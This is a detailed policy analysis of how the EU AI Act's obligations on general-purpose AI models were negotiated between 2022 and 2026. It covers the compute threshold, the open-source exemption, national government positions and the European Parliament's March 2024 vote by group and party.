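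This shows that the lobbyists had access and that governments agreed with them, but not that the lobbying changed anyone's mind. The idea of regulating uses of AI predates Mistral, since it was the basis of the Commission's 2021 proposal, and governments had mostly kept to it in 2022. The lobbying probably had more effect on how hard France and Germany fought, because ministers do not normally risk a flagship law over a drafting principle.

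If the two governments wanted to protect these firms, their opposition to tiers is also odd. Spain's upper tier was for the most powerful models, which were mostly American, and it would have left Mistral and Aleph Alpha with the lighter duties. The most likely explanation is that the firms, or at least Mistral, hoped to build such models themselves, since a threshold that only OpenAI crossed in 2023 could apply to a successful European competitor two years later.

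In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was investing €15 million in it. Mistral had negotiated the deal while lobbying against the rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the start-up had served as a front for Microsoft. The deal weakened the claim that lighter rules would make Europe independent of American companies, but it did not affect the argument that the duties were too expensive for a start-up.

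### The Parliament's reply and the December trilogue

The joint paper put Spain in a difficult position, because the three governments needed only one more country, of any size, to block the law. Table.Media reported on 21 November that no qualified majority for binding rules on foundation models was in sight.

The Parliament refused to drop binding rules. Its negotiators would accept a code if the law also contained basic duties for all models and binding rules for those with systemic risk, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. A technical meeting on 27 November made no progress.

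Spain sent the other governments a new text the next day. The Council of the EU document of 28 November already contains much of the final chapter, including the term "general-purpose AI model". Under this draft:

- Every provider had to evaluate its model, document it, inform downstream companies, respect copyright and mark AI-generated output.
- Providers of models with systemic risk also had to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.
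- A model would fall into the upper tier if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.
- Providers could show that they complied by following a code of practice or in another adequate way.

Spain presented all this to the governments as "only very limited obligations". Neither the Council's 2022 position nor the Parliament's mandate had included the codes, so Spain very likely took them from the joint paper. The three governments had wanted a code instead of legal duties, but Spain made the codes a way to comply with such duties.

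The ambassadors argued about the text on 1 December. France still wanted self-regulation, while other countries had become somewhat more flexible, according to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*. Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* reports that the ambassadors nevertheless approved a revised mandate that day.

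The trilogue began on 6 December, and negotiators agreed provisional terms on general-purpose models by early the next morning. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that talks over police use of AI then delayed the rest of the agreement. Negotiators reached the full deal late on 8 December.

The final terms differed from Spain's draft in three important ways. First, the negotiators lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. By the usual rule of thumb, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have crossed Spain's threshold at about 830 billion parameters and crosses the final one at about 83 billion. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25, which is above the final threshold but below Spain's. Second, they limited the duty to evaluate models to the upper tier. Third, they let the Commission change the threshold by delegated act,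 which the Parliament can veto, instead of by implementing act.

### Who gave way on what

| Issue | Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding duties | Codes of conduct, with a compulsory model card | Binding duties, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |
| Tiers | One set of duties for all, plus extra ones for generative AI | No tiers | Two tiers |
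| Documentation | Technical documentation and instructions for downstream firms | Model card | Technical documentation and information for downstream firms |
| Testing | All providers | Red-teaming results as a possible item on the card | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Reducing risks | All providers | Left to the codes | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Training data | Checks for bias and unsuitable sources, and a summary of copyrighted material | Not mentioned | Copyright policy and public summary of training content |
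| Energy | Follow standards for saving energy, once they exist | Not mentioned | Document known or estimated consumption |
| Quality management system | Required | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Public register | All foundation models | Not mentioned | Commission's list of models with systemic risk |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2 percent of turnover | None at first | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |

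The Parliament gave up the demands that would have burdened Mistral and Aleph Alpha most, such as testing and risk reduction for every model. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was fine.

France, Germany and Italy lost the argument over whether the law should bind model developers. They had wanted no tiers and no sanctions at first, but the December deal included two tiers and higher fines than the Parliament had asked for. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* concludes that the deal took some of its substance from the Parliament and its structural approach from the Council. That is roughly right, but the Parliament's most demanding duties now applied to very few models. In early 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one model above the threshold for those duties, GPT-4.

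Much also remained undecided. According to Don't Spy EU, a campaign against AI surveillance, Benifei had wanted the Parliament to keep oversight of key decisions rather than leave them to the AI Office. He won the Parliament a veto over changes to the threshold, but it got no vote on the code of practice that would fill in the duties.

### The ambassadors' approval in February 2024

The governments still had to approve the deal, and for several weeks their approval was uncertain. Belgium, which took over the Council presidency in January, presented the final text on the 24th. IBTimes UK's *EU Provides Final Seal Of Approval For World's First Artificial Intelligence Laws* reports that most states complained they had too little time to analyse it, and names France as the main opponent.

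On 30 January, Wissing announced that Germany would support the agreement, after his party, the liberal FDP, dropped its objections. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* explains that France followed once it had obtained two concessions. The systemic-risk threshold would be updated regularly, and a recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) would protect business secrets when providers disclose information relevant to copyright. The French economy ministry said, "The French position has become favourable because we have been heard."

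The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Italy had also voiced fears about the agreement, and Austria sent the other governments a statement about data protection that had little to do with the obligations on AI models. Table.Media reports that the ambassadors gave the Commission several extra tasks, and that Germany and France had asked for action on practical questions.

France's gain on the threshold was valuable because regular updates can keep European developers below it. Training runs grow every year, so a fixed threshold would eventually catch them. The definition of a model with systemic risk did not change, but a source told Agence Europe that Paris would have to give "close attention" to the later acts.

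Germany presented the result as a success. The German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (2024) wrote that the duties on models were limited and simple "not least due to the advocacy of the Federal Government". It mentioned the stricter conditions for powerful models without complaint, although Germany had opposed any second tier ten weeks earlier. Ministers gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, again unanimously.

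### Party family or national industry

These were the main parties in the three governments:

| Government | Governing parties | Their groups in the Parliament in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Renaissance, MoDem, Horizons | Renew Europe |
| Germany | SPD | Socialists and Democrats |
| | Greens | Greens/European Free Alliance |
| | FDP | Renew Europe |
| Italy | Brothers of Italy | European Conservatives and Reformists |
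| | Lega | Identity and Democracy |
| | Forza Italia | European People's Party |

Every political group except The Left had a member party in at least one of these governments, so party ideology is unlikely to explain why they agreed on the same two-page paper.

The contradiction between Parliament and Council varies widely among these parties and is sharpest for the German Greens. Their group in the Parliament had voted unanimously for the committee text and gone furthest in seeking rules for models. In Berlin, a Green, Robert Habeck, ran the economy ministry, which shared the lead on the AI Act with the justice ministry. The SPD faced a similar contradiction, though it held neither ministry. Its group had also voted unanimously in favour, but its chancellor led the government that then asked for codes of conduct.

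The joint paper hardly contradicts the FDP's earlier position. Svenja Hahn, the FDP member who negotiated for Renew in the Parliament, had said in June 2023 that risk always lies in the application, and the paper says nearly the same. The Italian government had little to reverse either, because the members from Brothers of Italy and Lega had abstained in the committee vote. Of the three parties, only Forza Italia belonged to a group that had mostly voted in favour.

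Two of the Parliament's leading negotiators, Benifei and Voss, also came from parties that were in opposition at home, the Democratic Party in Italy and the CDU in Germany. They could insist on binding rules without embarrassing a minister of their own party.

National industry explains the timing better than party politics does. The same parties had governed all three countries in December 2022, when the Council adopted its much milder position without a crisis, but Mistral did not exist then. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) summarises the political scientist Tanja Börzel's concept of "foot-dragging", in which a government delays a costly EU policy either to stop it or to receive compensation. France did this, and settled for changes useful to a company like Mistral.

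Spain also seems to fit this explanation. Like Germany, it had a Socialist-led government, but it had no comparable model developer and promoted the tiers that Germany rejected. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Spain held the Council presidency, which is supposed to find a compromise, and might have argued differently in another year.

Unlike France and Germany, Italy had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha, and the accounts of the lobbying do not mention an Italian one. Its ministers may have signed because they generally disliked regulation, or because they wanted to take part in the industrial cooperation on AI that the three countries had discussed at a summit in October.

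When Germany's resistance ended depended on party politics within its governing coalition. Germany usually abstains in the Council when coalition partners cannot agree, which is in effect a vote against. The FDP had won about 11 percent of the vote in 2021, but as long as it objected, the SPD and the Greens could not secure Germany's support for obligations that their colleagues in the European Parliament had helped to write.

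## The exemption for open-source models

The December 2023 deal also settled whether developers that give their models away should have the same duties as those that sell access. Anyone can download, run and modify an open model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the developer cannot take back the copies. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not distinguish between open and closed development, but the later texts differed on this point.

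### The Council and the legal affairs committee in 2022

The *French compromise proposal* (May 2022) covered general-purpose systems however they reached the market, "including as open source software". It would have required developers to cooperate with companies that built on their systems. Ministers kept the phrase in the position they adopted that December, which had no exemption for open source.

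In August the American think tank Brookings (2022) called this an "unusual, and harmful" step that would create legal liability for open models and so undermine their development. Developers had just released two prominent ones, the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Open Future's *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems* explains the worry that scattered teams of developers would struggle to comply with rules written for companies, and might be liable for uses they could not control.

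The Council's text was milder than its critics suggested. Open Future notes that it exempted small and medium-sized firms, systems intended only for research, and any provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions. An open-source developer might have qualified by prohibiting such uses in its licence, though it was unclear who would enforce the licence.

The Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted a much wider exemption. Axel Voss of the European People's Party drafted its opinion, which the committee adopted by 17 votes to 1 (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee*, 2022). Under its opinion, the Act would not have applied to open-source systems until someone offered them "in return for payment", including payment for technical support (Open Future, *JURI opinion includes GPAI but exempts open source AI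 systems*, 2022). Whoever commercialised the system would then have taken over most of the original developer's duties.

The vote covered the whole opinion, so it does not measure support for this clause. The two committees in charge of the bill were free to ignore the opinion.

Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, made a proposal closer to the eventual law. It would have exempted open models not offered as a commercial service, provided the developer published the information downstream companies needed to comply. Mozilla thus treated openness as a substitute for paperwork rather than a reason to leave a model unregulated.

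### Why the Parliament kept open foundation models in

The European Parliament's mandate of June 2023 exempted free and open-source AI components but not foundation models. Article 28b applied even to models "provided under free and open source licences", according to the Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023).

The same text praised open source at length, citing Commission research that free software could contribute €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP. It stated that posting components on an open repository, a public site for sharing code and models, should not count as placing them on the market. Article 28b required compliance before a model went on the market or into service, so a developer who only uploaded a model could have argued that the article never applied. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) had pointed out this ambiguity when the committees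 voted in May.

Two organisations that promote openness judged the exemption very differently. In *EU* (2023), Free Software Foundation Europe welcomed a "far-reaching exemption" for non-profits and very small projects. Open Future doubted that the exemption covered anything beyond components that do nothing on their own. Open Future was closer to the truth about models, because the text explicitly excluded them from the exemption.

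Open Future objected to Article 28b mainly on competition grounds. It argued that only the largest companies could afford to comply, so the duties would protect them from smaller rivals, including the open-source developers best placed to challenge them. It still wanted basic requirements for every foundation model, including open-source ones, and further requirements for models that companies sold or deployed at scale.

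In July 2023, Open Future published a joint paper with Hugging Face and GitHub, which host open models and code, and EleutherAI, LAION and Creative Commons. According to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), the groups sought to balance safeguards with the value of open development. EleutherAI's *Supporting OS in the AI Act* lists their requests, which included proportionate duties for foundation models, no duties for merely developing components together and posting them, and permission for researchers to do limited testing in real-world conditions.

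### How the exemption took its final form

On 28 November 2023 Spain asked the other governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The note from the Council of the EU contains the question but not the answers, so it does not show which governments wanted the exemption.

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) is a negotiating draft dated 6 December, the day the last trilogue began. It would have exempted open models from the whole Act except for a few listed duties, including the training-data summary. The copyright policy was in square brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. The draft already applied the heavier duties to open models with systemic risk.

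The exemption in the adopted Article 53 reverses this structure and is narrower. It lists the two duties that do not apply to open models, technical documentation and information for downstream companies. All other duties still apply, including the copyright policy. Article 54 also exempts developers of open models from appointing a representative in the EU. The final preamble omits the Parliament's statement that posting a model on a repository does not count as placing it on the market. Recital 103 says only that posting a model there does not, in itself, count as making money from it.

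The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains the split. Publishing a model's weights and architecture reveals much of what the documentation would contain, but not necessarily what the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright. The December draft added that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards.

Some advocates of openness had wanted more disclosure. Open Future criticised the Parliament for requiring a summary only of copyrighted training data, and wanted developers to disclose all their training data. The summary required under the final rules covers all training content, though not in full detail.

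### One model in four cases

Suppose a Californian company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 2.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations, about a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. The company then trains a 150-billion-parameter version on the same data, which takes 1.35 × 10^25 operations and exceeds the threshold. It can release either version openly, under a free licence and at no charge, or keep the weights private and sell access.

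| Duty | Small, closed | Small, open | Large, closed | Large, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes | Yes |
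| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Releasing the models openly exempts the company from three duties for the small model but none for the large one. The exemption removes a modest amount of work, since a company that publishes its model's architecture and instructions has already done part of the paperwork. But the documentation required without the exemption also covers things an open release may leave out, such as energy consumption and how the developer selected its data. A European firm building a recruitment tool on the small open model has no legal right to that information from the developer.

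If the company contested the large model's classification, it could cite the model's openness, but under Recital 104 openness alone does not exempt a model from the duties.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

A company that sells access to a model can block a dangerous user or switch the model off, but it can't do either with copies people have downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to ignore its safety instructions. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* listed the release strategy and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that affect systemic risk.

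Supporters of a wide exemption replied that regulating open models would stifle innovation and the sharing of knowledge, according to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024). Open release also lets outside researchers study a model without asking its developer. These are real benefits, but finding a flaw does not remove it from copies on other people's computers. Openness is therefore a stronger argument for exempting models from the documentation duties than for exempting very capable models from testing before release.

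Some of the heavier duties nevertheless suit open models poorly. Protecting weights from theft has little point after publication, and a developer may never hear of an incident involving someone else's copy. Safety therefore depends mostly on testing before release. The power to recall a model, which a Commission spokesman mentioned in September 2026, is also weaker for open models. The Commission could make a company stop distributing the weights, but it could hardly find and delete every copy.

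Some real models resemble the large open model in the table. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights it released in July 2024. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* cites an early count of models above the threshold that included Mistral Large 2, released that same month, seven months after the deal. The exemption soon stopped helping Mistral, Europe's best-known open-model developer, with its largest models.

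### Where the parties stood

There is no sign of a roll-call vote on the exemption alone, so its supporters cannot be counted by group.

Voss's opinion is the clearest evidence of a political position, and it shows that at least one leading member of the European People's Party supported a wide exemption. Yet Voss also helped negotiate the 2023 text that imposed strict duties on open foundation models while calling for open source to flourish. Nearly all of his group's committee members voted for that text, as did the Socialists and the Greens.

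French officials wrote open source into the definition in 2022, before Mistral existed. By the time France opposed binding rules in November 2023, Mistral had released its first model under a free licence. An exemption for smaller open models clearly suited the company, but France went further and asked for no binding duties on models at all.

### What counts as open source

The Act describes the licence and the information that a developer must publish, but it does not formally define "open source". Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) concludes that this gives the Commission some flexibility in enforcement. The Commission published its interpretation in guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply.

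CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* summarises the conditions for the exemption as a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public access to the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies above a certain number of users.

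Many models that their developers call open therefore do not qualify. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. Mistral released Large 2 for research and non-commercial use only, so its licence would have disqualified it even if the model had been below the compute threshold.

The condition on monetisation resembles the payment test in Voss's 2022 opinion. It is also the hardest condition to apply, because companies that give away weights often earn money from related services. Recital 103 counts paid technical support as monetisation, so a start-up that sells help with its own free model could lose the exemption under a strict reading. Under a loose reading, large companies could use free models to attract paying customers and still avoid the paperwork.

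Under the guidelines, someone who modifies an open model using more than a third of its original training compute may also become a provider with duties of their own, according to CADE Project. For the small model above, the threshold would be about 9 × 10^23 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. Until it does, the AI Office will apply them, and the Commission can revise them without a vote in the Parliament.

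### Chinese models and European sovereignty

In 2022 advocates hoped that open models would strengthen smaller European developers, but by 2026 European companies were increasingly adopting Chinese open models. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 percent by moving to DeepSeek-V3.

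The other attraction of open models is sovereignty. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, and Claude Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. Macron warned at the G7 summit that an American ability to cut off access overnight would hurt both European customers and the AI companies. A company that has downloaded an open model can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government decides, though for the same reason a dangerous model cannot be recalled.

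The exemption applies regardless of the developer's nationality. A Chinese developer whose open model meets the conditions and stays below the threshold needs neither documentation nor a representative in the EU, so the AI Office has no local contact if something goes wrong.

虎嗅网 also states that frontier Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters must meet all the systemic-risk duties, but the Act has no such test. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the compute threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users.

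Despite these arguments, there is no sign of a formal proposal in 2025 or 2026 to widen or narrow the exemption. The European Parliament described the AI Omnibus, the 2026 law amending the Act, as keeping the Act's main provisions.

The supply of Chinese models may change before the European rules do. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI at the September 2026 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies while Beijing was considering curbs on Chinese models. If China stopped exporting new weights, European companies could keep the models they had, but these would gradually fall behind newer ones.

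## The final vote of March 2024 and the 2024 election manifestos

The governments had approved the December deal in February. The Parliament voted on it on 13 March 2024, three months before the European elections, in a single roll call on the whole text. Members passed it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and another 87 members did not vote. HowTheyVote.eu, a website that compiles the Parliament's voting records, breaks the result down by group:

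| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew Europe | 80 | 2 | 7 |
| European People's Party | 153 | 1 | 4 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38 | 8 | 13 |
| Identity and Democracy | 41 | 1 | 11 |
| No group | 20 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 523 | 46 | 49 |

The European People's Party, the Socialists and Renew supplied 362 votes, more than half of the 618 cast, so the law would have passed without the 79 votes from the two groups further right. If every supporter in those two groups and in the European People's Party had voted against it, the law would still have passed, by 291 to 278. But seven of those 291 votes came from Hungary's Fidesz, and if Fidesz had switched as well, the law would have failed by one vote. A right-wing majority against the AI Act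 was therefore barely numerically possible in 2024, though nobody tried to assemble one.

Compared with the vote on the Parliament's opening position in June 2023, support rose by 24 votes and opposition by 18, while abstentions fell from 93 to 49. Eight members had explained in 2023 why they voted against the committee text or abstained. Five of them now voted in favour: Arba Kokalari, Andreas Schwab, Andrus Ansip, Dita Charanzová and Anders Vistisen. Kokalari, Schwab and Ansip had objected to strict limits on facial recognition by the police, and the December deal loosened those limits.

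By contrast, Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, had supported the bill in 2023 and rejected any biometric identification in public places, but he voted against the bill in March 2024. These are only a few members, but their votes fit the dispute over surveillance much better than the dispute over general-purpose models.

The opposition from France, Germany and Italy four months earlier is not visible in how their members voted. They cast 184 of their 223 votes in favour, or 83 percent, compared with 85 percent for the Parliament as a whole.

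### What members said about the models

General-purpose models took up little of the debate on 12 March. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), the longest passage on them came from Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. He credited the Parliament with the idea of a binding framework for the models and said the law would not have been effective without one. He described the duties as simple transparency for all models and stricter requirements for the powerful ones.

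The Socialists and the Greens presented the duties as a victory. Petar Vitanov, who again spoke for the Socialists, said the Parliament had fought to include foundation models. Brando Benifei, the Socialist co-rapporteur, said the Parliament's negotiators had held firm on the safety of the most powerful models. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens gave the regulation of foundation models as one reason to accept a law that was weaker than he had wanted.

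His colleague Kim van Sparrentak was the only speaker who asked for more on this subject. She wanted developers to have to test every language model and image generator, whatever its size. The Parliament had proposed roughly this in 2023 but gave it up in the negotiations.

Dragoș Tudorache, the co-rapporteur from Renew, looked furthest ahead, telling members to prepare for artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI more intelligent than a human being. He said it would raise "even existential questions" and that the Act was a first answer to them. He also wanted the AI Office to work with its American and British counterparts.

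The European People's Party supplied the most votes for the model duties but did the least to defend them, and none of its speakers mentioned them. Deirdre Clune, who had called transparency for large models the "absolute minimum" in 2023, praised the Act in general terms. Axel Voss thought that the law would be right for a leading AI nation, but that Europe was not one, and warned against turning the EU into the world's parking-ticket office. Most speeches lasted only a minute or two, so the group's silence on the duties is weak evidence of hostility.

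After the vote, the other groups claimed credit for the Act. The Socialists said the law had become reality "thanks to S&Ds", according to Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024). Renew Europe said it had played a crucial role in securing clear rules and safeguards for foundation models. The Greens said the largest models "will now have to be fully tested before entering the EU". That overstates the Act's requirements, since no authority has to approve the test results before a model is released.

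### Why most of The Left voted against

The Left was the only group in which most members opposed the law, and it complained that the law was too weak. Kateřina Konečná told the plenary that the text allowed biometric surveillance of citizens and put the profits of the richest ahead of safety. She said it was better to be second in the world than to signal that snooping was acceptable. Cornelia Ernst welcomed the protections for workers but objected to the long list of exceptions for live facial recognition and to the lack of bans on AI at the borders. Sandra Pereira, a Portuguese member, expected employers to use AI to exploit workers.

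None of the three mentioned general-purpose models, but the group did mention the companies that build them. In the statement quoted by Brussels Signal, it accused the EU of putting "the interests of Big Tech over citizens' safety". It expanded on this accusation in a podcast with Ernst and a campaigner from Corporate Europe Observatory. The Left's *The EU's AI Act*, which introduces the episode, claims that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft descended on Brussels when the Parliament tried to rein them in.

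The Left's 21 votes against the Act are therefore poor evidence that the group opposes the duties on general-purpose AI models. It thinks the Act is too lenient on Google and OpenAI, so it is unlikely to want lighter duties for them. But those who voted against the Act were prepared to lose these duties along with the rest of the law, which makes the group an unreliable partner in a vote on a whole law. Four of its members, including Nikolaj Villumsen from Denmark and Malin Björk from Sweden, voted for the Act, and four abstained.

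Four of the six Greens who voted against belonged to the Pirate parties of Germany and Czechia. Patrick Breyer's *Pirates*, a press release issued before the vote, gives facial recognition as their reason. Breyer argued that the Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance but ended up legitimising it. His Czech colleague Marcel Kolaja saw a clear need for AI rules and was pleased with those he had negotiated for software that monitors students during online exams. But he thought the law's negatives outweighed its positives. Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan separatist who sat in no group, made a similar argument, citing the Spanish state's use of the Pegasus spyware against Catalans.

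The Left and the Greens together cast 27 of the 46 votes against the AI Act in March 2024, so most of the opposition came from groups that had wanted tougher rules, at least on surveillance.

### Why most of the radical right voted for

The two groups to the right of the European People's Party voted 79 to 9 in favour, with 24 abstentions. Four national delegations supplied 63 of the 79 votes. The table also includes three other nationalist parties and is based on a count of names in the roll call published by the European Parliament. Members appear under the party whose list they were elected on, or the party they had since joined.

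| Party | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and Justice and its allies (Poland) | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| National Rally (France) | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Lega (Italy) | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Brothers of Italy | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fidesz (Hungary) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Vox (Spain) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Alternative for Germany | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Jean-Lin Lacapelle of National Rally, speaking for Identity and Democracy, called the law necessary because of AI's impact and dangers. As an example of the dangers, he cited a faked video of Marine Le Pen speaking Russian, which he said a spokesman for Macron's party had spread. He was glad that the police could use AI to look for kidnap victims and investigate terrorist threats. He also welcomed the Parliament's failure to secure proposals from the left, such as a ban on using AI to predict illegal border crossings. He said Europe had lost the fight to create its own Google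 or Amazon and should now try to win the one over AI, so that it would not be caught between China and the United States.

The European Conservatives and Reformists had also got some of what they wanted. Kosma Złotowski of Law and Justice listed the exclusion of research and development, lighter demands on small companies, a stronger role for regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for testing new products) and guarantees for civil rights. He hoped the Act would not hinder innovation.

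Vincenzo Sofo of Brothers of Italy complained that Google's image generator was so full of politically correct algorithms that it would not produce portraits of white men. He saw this as proof that AI could become a weapon for manipulating people's minds. His complaint is an argument for controlling large American developers, and it concerns what a model does before anyone builds it into another product. But nothing in his speech suggests that he wanted the evaluations and incident reports in Article 55, which would not necessarily have caught the fault he described.

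The radical right liked the police exceptions, disliked American technology companies and wanted European rivals to them. These positions do not imply support for the obligations on general-purpose AI models themselves, and a party that wants a French or Italian equivalent of OpenAI may come to see those obligations as an obstacle.

Government membership may explain part of the shift in Italy. The one member from Brothers of Italy and the three from Lega had abstained in the 2023 committee vote, but by March 2024 their own ministers had approved the deal. However, members elected for the Civic Democrats, who led the Czech government, abstained, while National Rally, which was in opposition, voted in favour with no defections. Voting in favour also carried little political risk, since the law was certain to pass and opposing it three months before an election would have looked like defending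 deepfakes and Silicon Valley.

### The 19 German abstentions

Of the 85 German members who voted, 61 supported the law, five opposed it and 19 abstained. The abstainers made up 22 percent of the delegation, against 8 percent in the whole Parliament. They came from four groups and did not share a reason:

| Party | Group | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative for Germany | Identity and Democracy | 9 |
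| FDP | Renew Europe | 5 |
| CSU | European People's Party | 2 |
| Die Linke | The Left | 2 |
| Free Voters | Renew Europe | 1 |

Christine Anderson of Alternative for Germany published an explanation the following week. In *AI*, Anderson (2024) worried mostly about governments. She feared that the police would search whole populations, that banks would restrict the payments of politically undesirable customers, and that AI would make a Chinese-style social credit system possible. She also warned that over-regulation could put Europe further behind in technology. She wrote that the other parties had blocked her party's amendments, but that rejecting the law "would have meant abandoning regulation altogether".

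Her colleague Markus Buchheit gave a different reason. He supported regulating AI in principle but thought national governments should do it because the EU was too slow. National regulation would be an odd way to govern general-purpose models, since the same model is sold in every member state and few national authorities could make OpenAI change it.

The FDP's abstention is more surprising, because Svenja Hahn had negotiated the law for Renew. After the committee vote in May 2023, she said that the Parliament's position bore "a clear liberal handwriting" and defied both conservative wishes for surveillance and left-wing fantasies of over-regulation, according to ALDE Party's *Svenja Hahn*. By January 2024 she had turned against the outcome, calling it "unspeakable" that Spain, as Council president, had produced a final text that departed from the trilogue agreement on crucial points, Table.Media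 reported. One of these departures, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, was that the police could use facial recognition on recorded footage without a court's approval.

In the March debate Hahn also objected that the law still contained bureaucracy and unclear passages, which large technology companies would cope with more easily than small firms. But she approved of its clear division of responsibilities along the value chain, from the model's developer to the firm that sells the finished product. That division is a large part of the purpose of the basic model duties, so her abstention does not show that she rejected them.

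Six weeks before the vote, the FDP's digital minister, Volker Wissing, had cleared the way for Germany to approve the same text in the Council. A German abstention there might have blocked the law, but abstentions do not count in the Parliament, so the party's members could record their discontent without risking a deal their own government had accepted.

The Bavarian CSU split three ways. Angelika Niebler and Marlene Mortler abstained, Markus Ferber was the only member of the European People's Party to vote against, and Manfred Weber, the group's leader, voted in favour. Monika Hohlmeier also voted in favour but later corrected her vote to an abstention, which did not change the result. Die Linke was also divided. Its two abstainers were Martina Michels and Helmut Scholz, while Martin Schirdewan and Ernst voted against. Niebler, Mortler, Michels and Scholz did not speak in the debate.

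### What members wanted after the election

Several speakers used the debate to say what Europe should do in the next parliamentary term. Nobody proposed repealing the obligations on general-purpose AI models. The speakers' disagreements about what to do next followed the usual left-right divide more closely than the vote had.

Voss made the most requests: guidelines as soon as possible, a single interpretation of the Act across the EU, fewer overlaps with other laws, extensive help for small companies, and easier access to data for training AI, including personal data, which would require adjusting the EU's data protection rules. Eva Maydell, also of the European People's Party, asked for legal certainty and investment. Pablo Arias Echeverría, a Spanish member of the group, wanted fewer bureaucratic barriers and no over-regulation. In Renew, Hahn asked the Commission to ensure that the Act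 did not slow innovation, and Charanzová said that it must not constrain companies.

The Socialists mostly wanted further laws and stronger institutions. Benifei looked forward to a directive on AI at work. Juan Fernando López Aguilar hoped that the AI Office would be the first step towards a European agency that could use sanctions to impose its obligations on the technology giants. In a written statement, Josianne Cutajar also wanted rules on civil liability. Van Sparrentak promised to keep fighting for stronger bans, environmental standards and wider testing.

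Members with these different plans could vote for the same law in March 2024, either because they saw its duties as a minimum to build on or because they saw them as the most regulation Europe could bear. Breton's message after the vote, that the EU was regulating "as little as possible – but as much as needed", was consistent with both views.

### How far a manifesto binds a group

The European parties were adopting their election manifestos at about the same time. These parties are federations of national parties, and each partly overlaps with a group in the Parliament. The European People's Party had held its congress in Bucharest the week before the vote. On the morning of 12 March Weber told the plenary that the party's manifesto called for a defence commissioner and a single market for defence. He spoke about security throughout, including in industrial production, food, energy and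 raw materials.

In the same speech, Weber praised the EU for reducing the burden on farmers instead of adding bureaucracy. The next day he voted for a law that required model developers to write documentation, test their models and report incidents. These positions are compatible, since a politician can want less paperwork for farms and more for AI developers such as OpenAI. But a party's general promise to cut regulation is a poor guide to how it will vote on a particular obligation.

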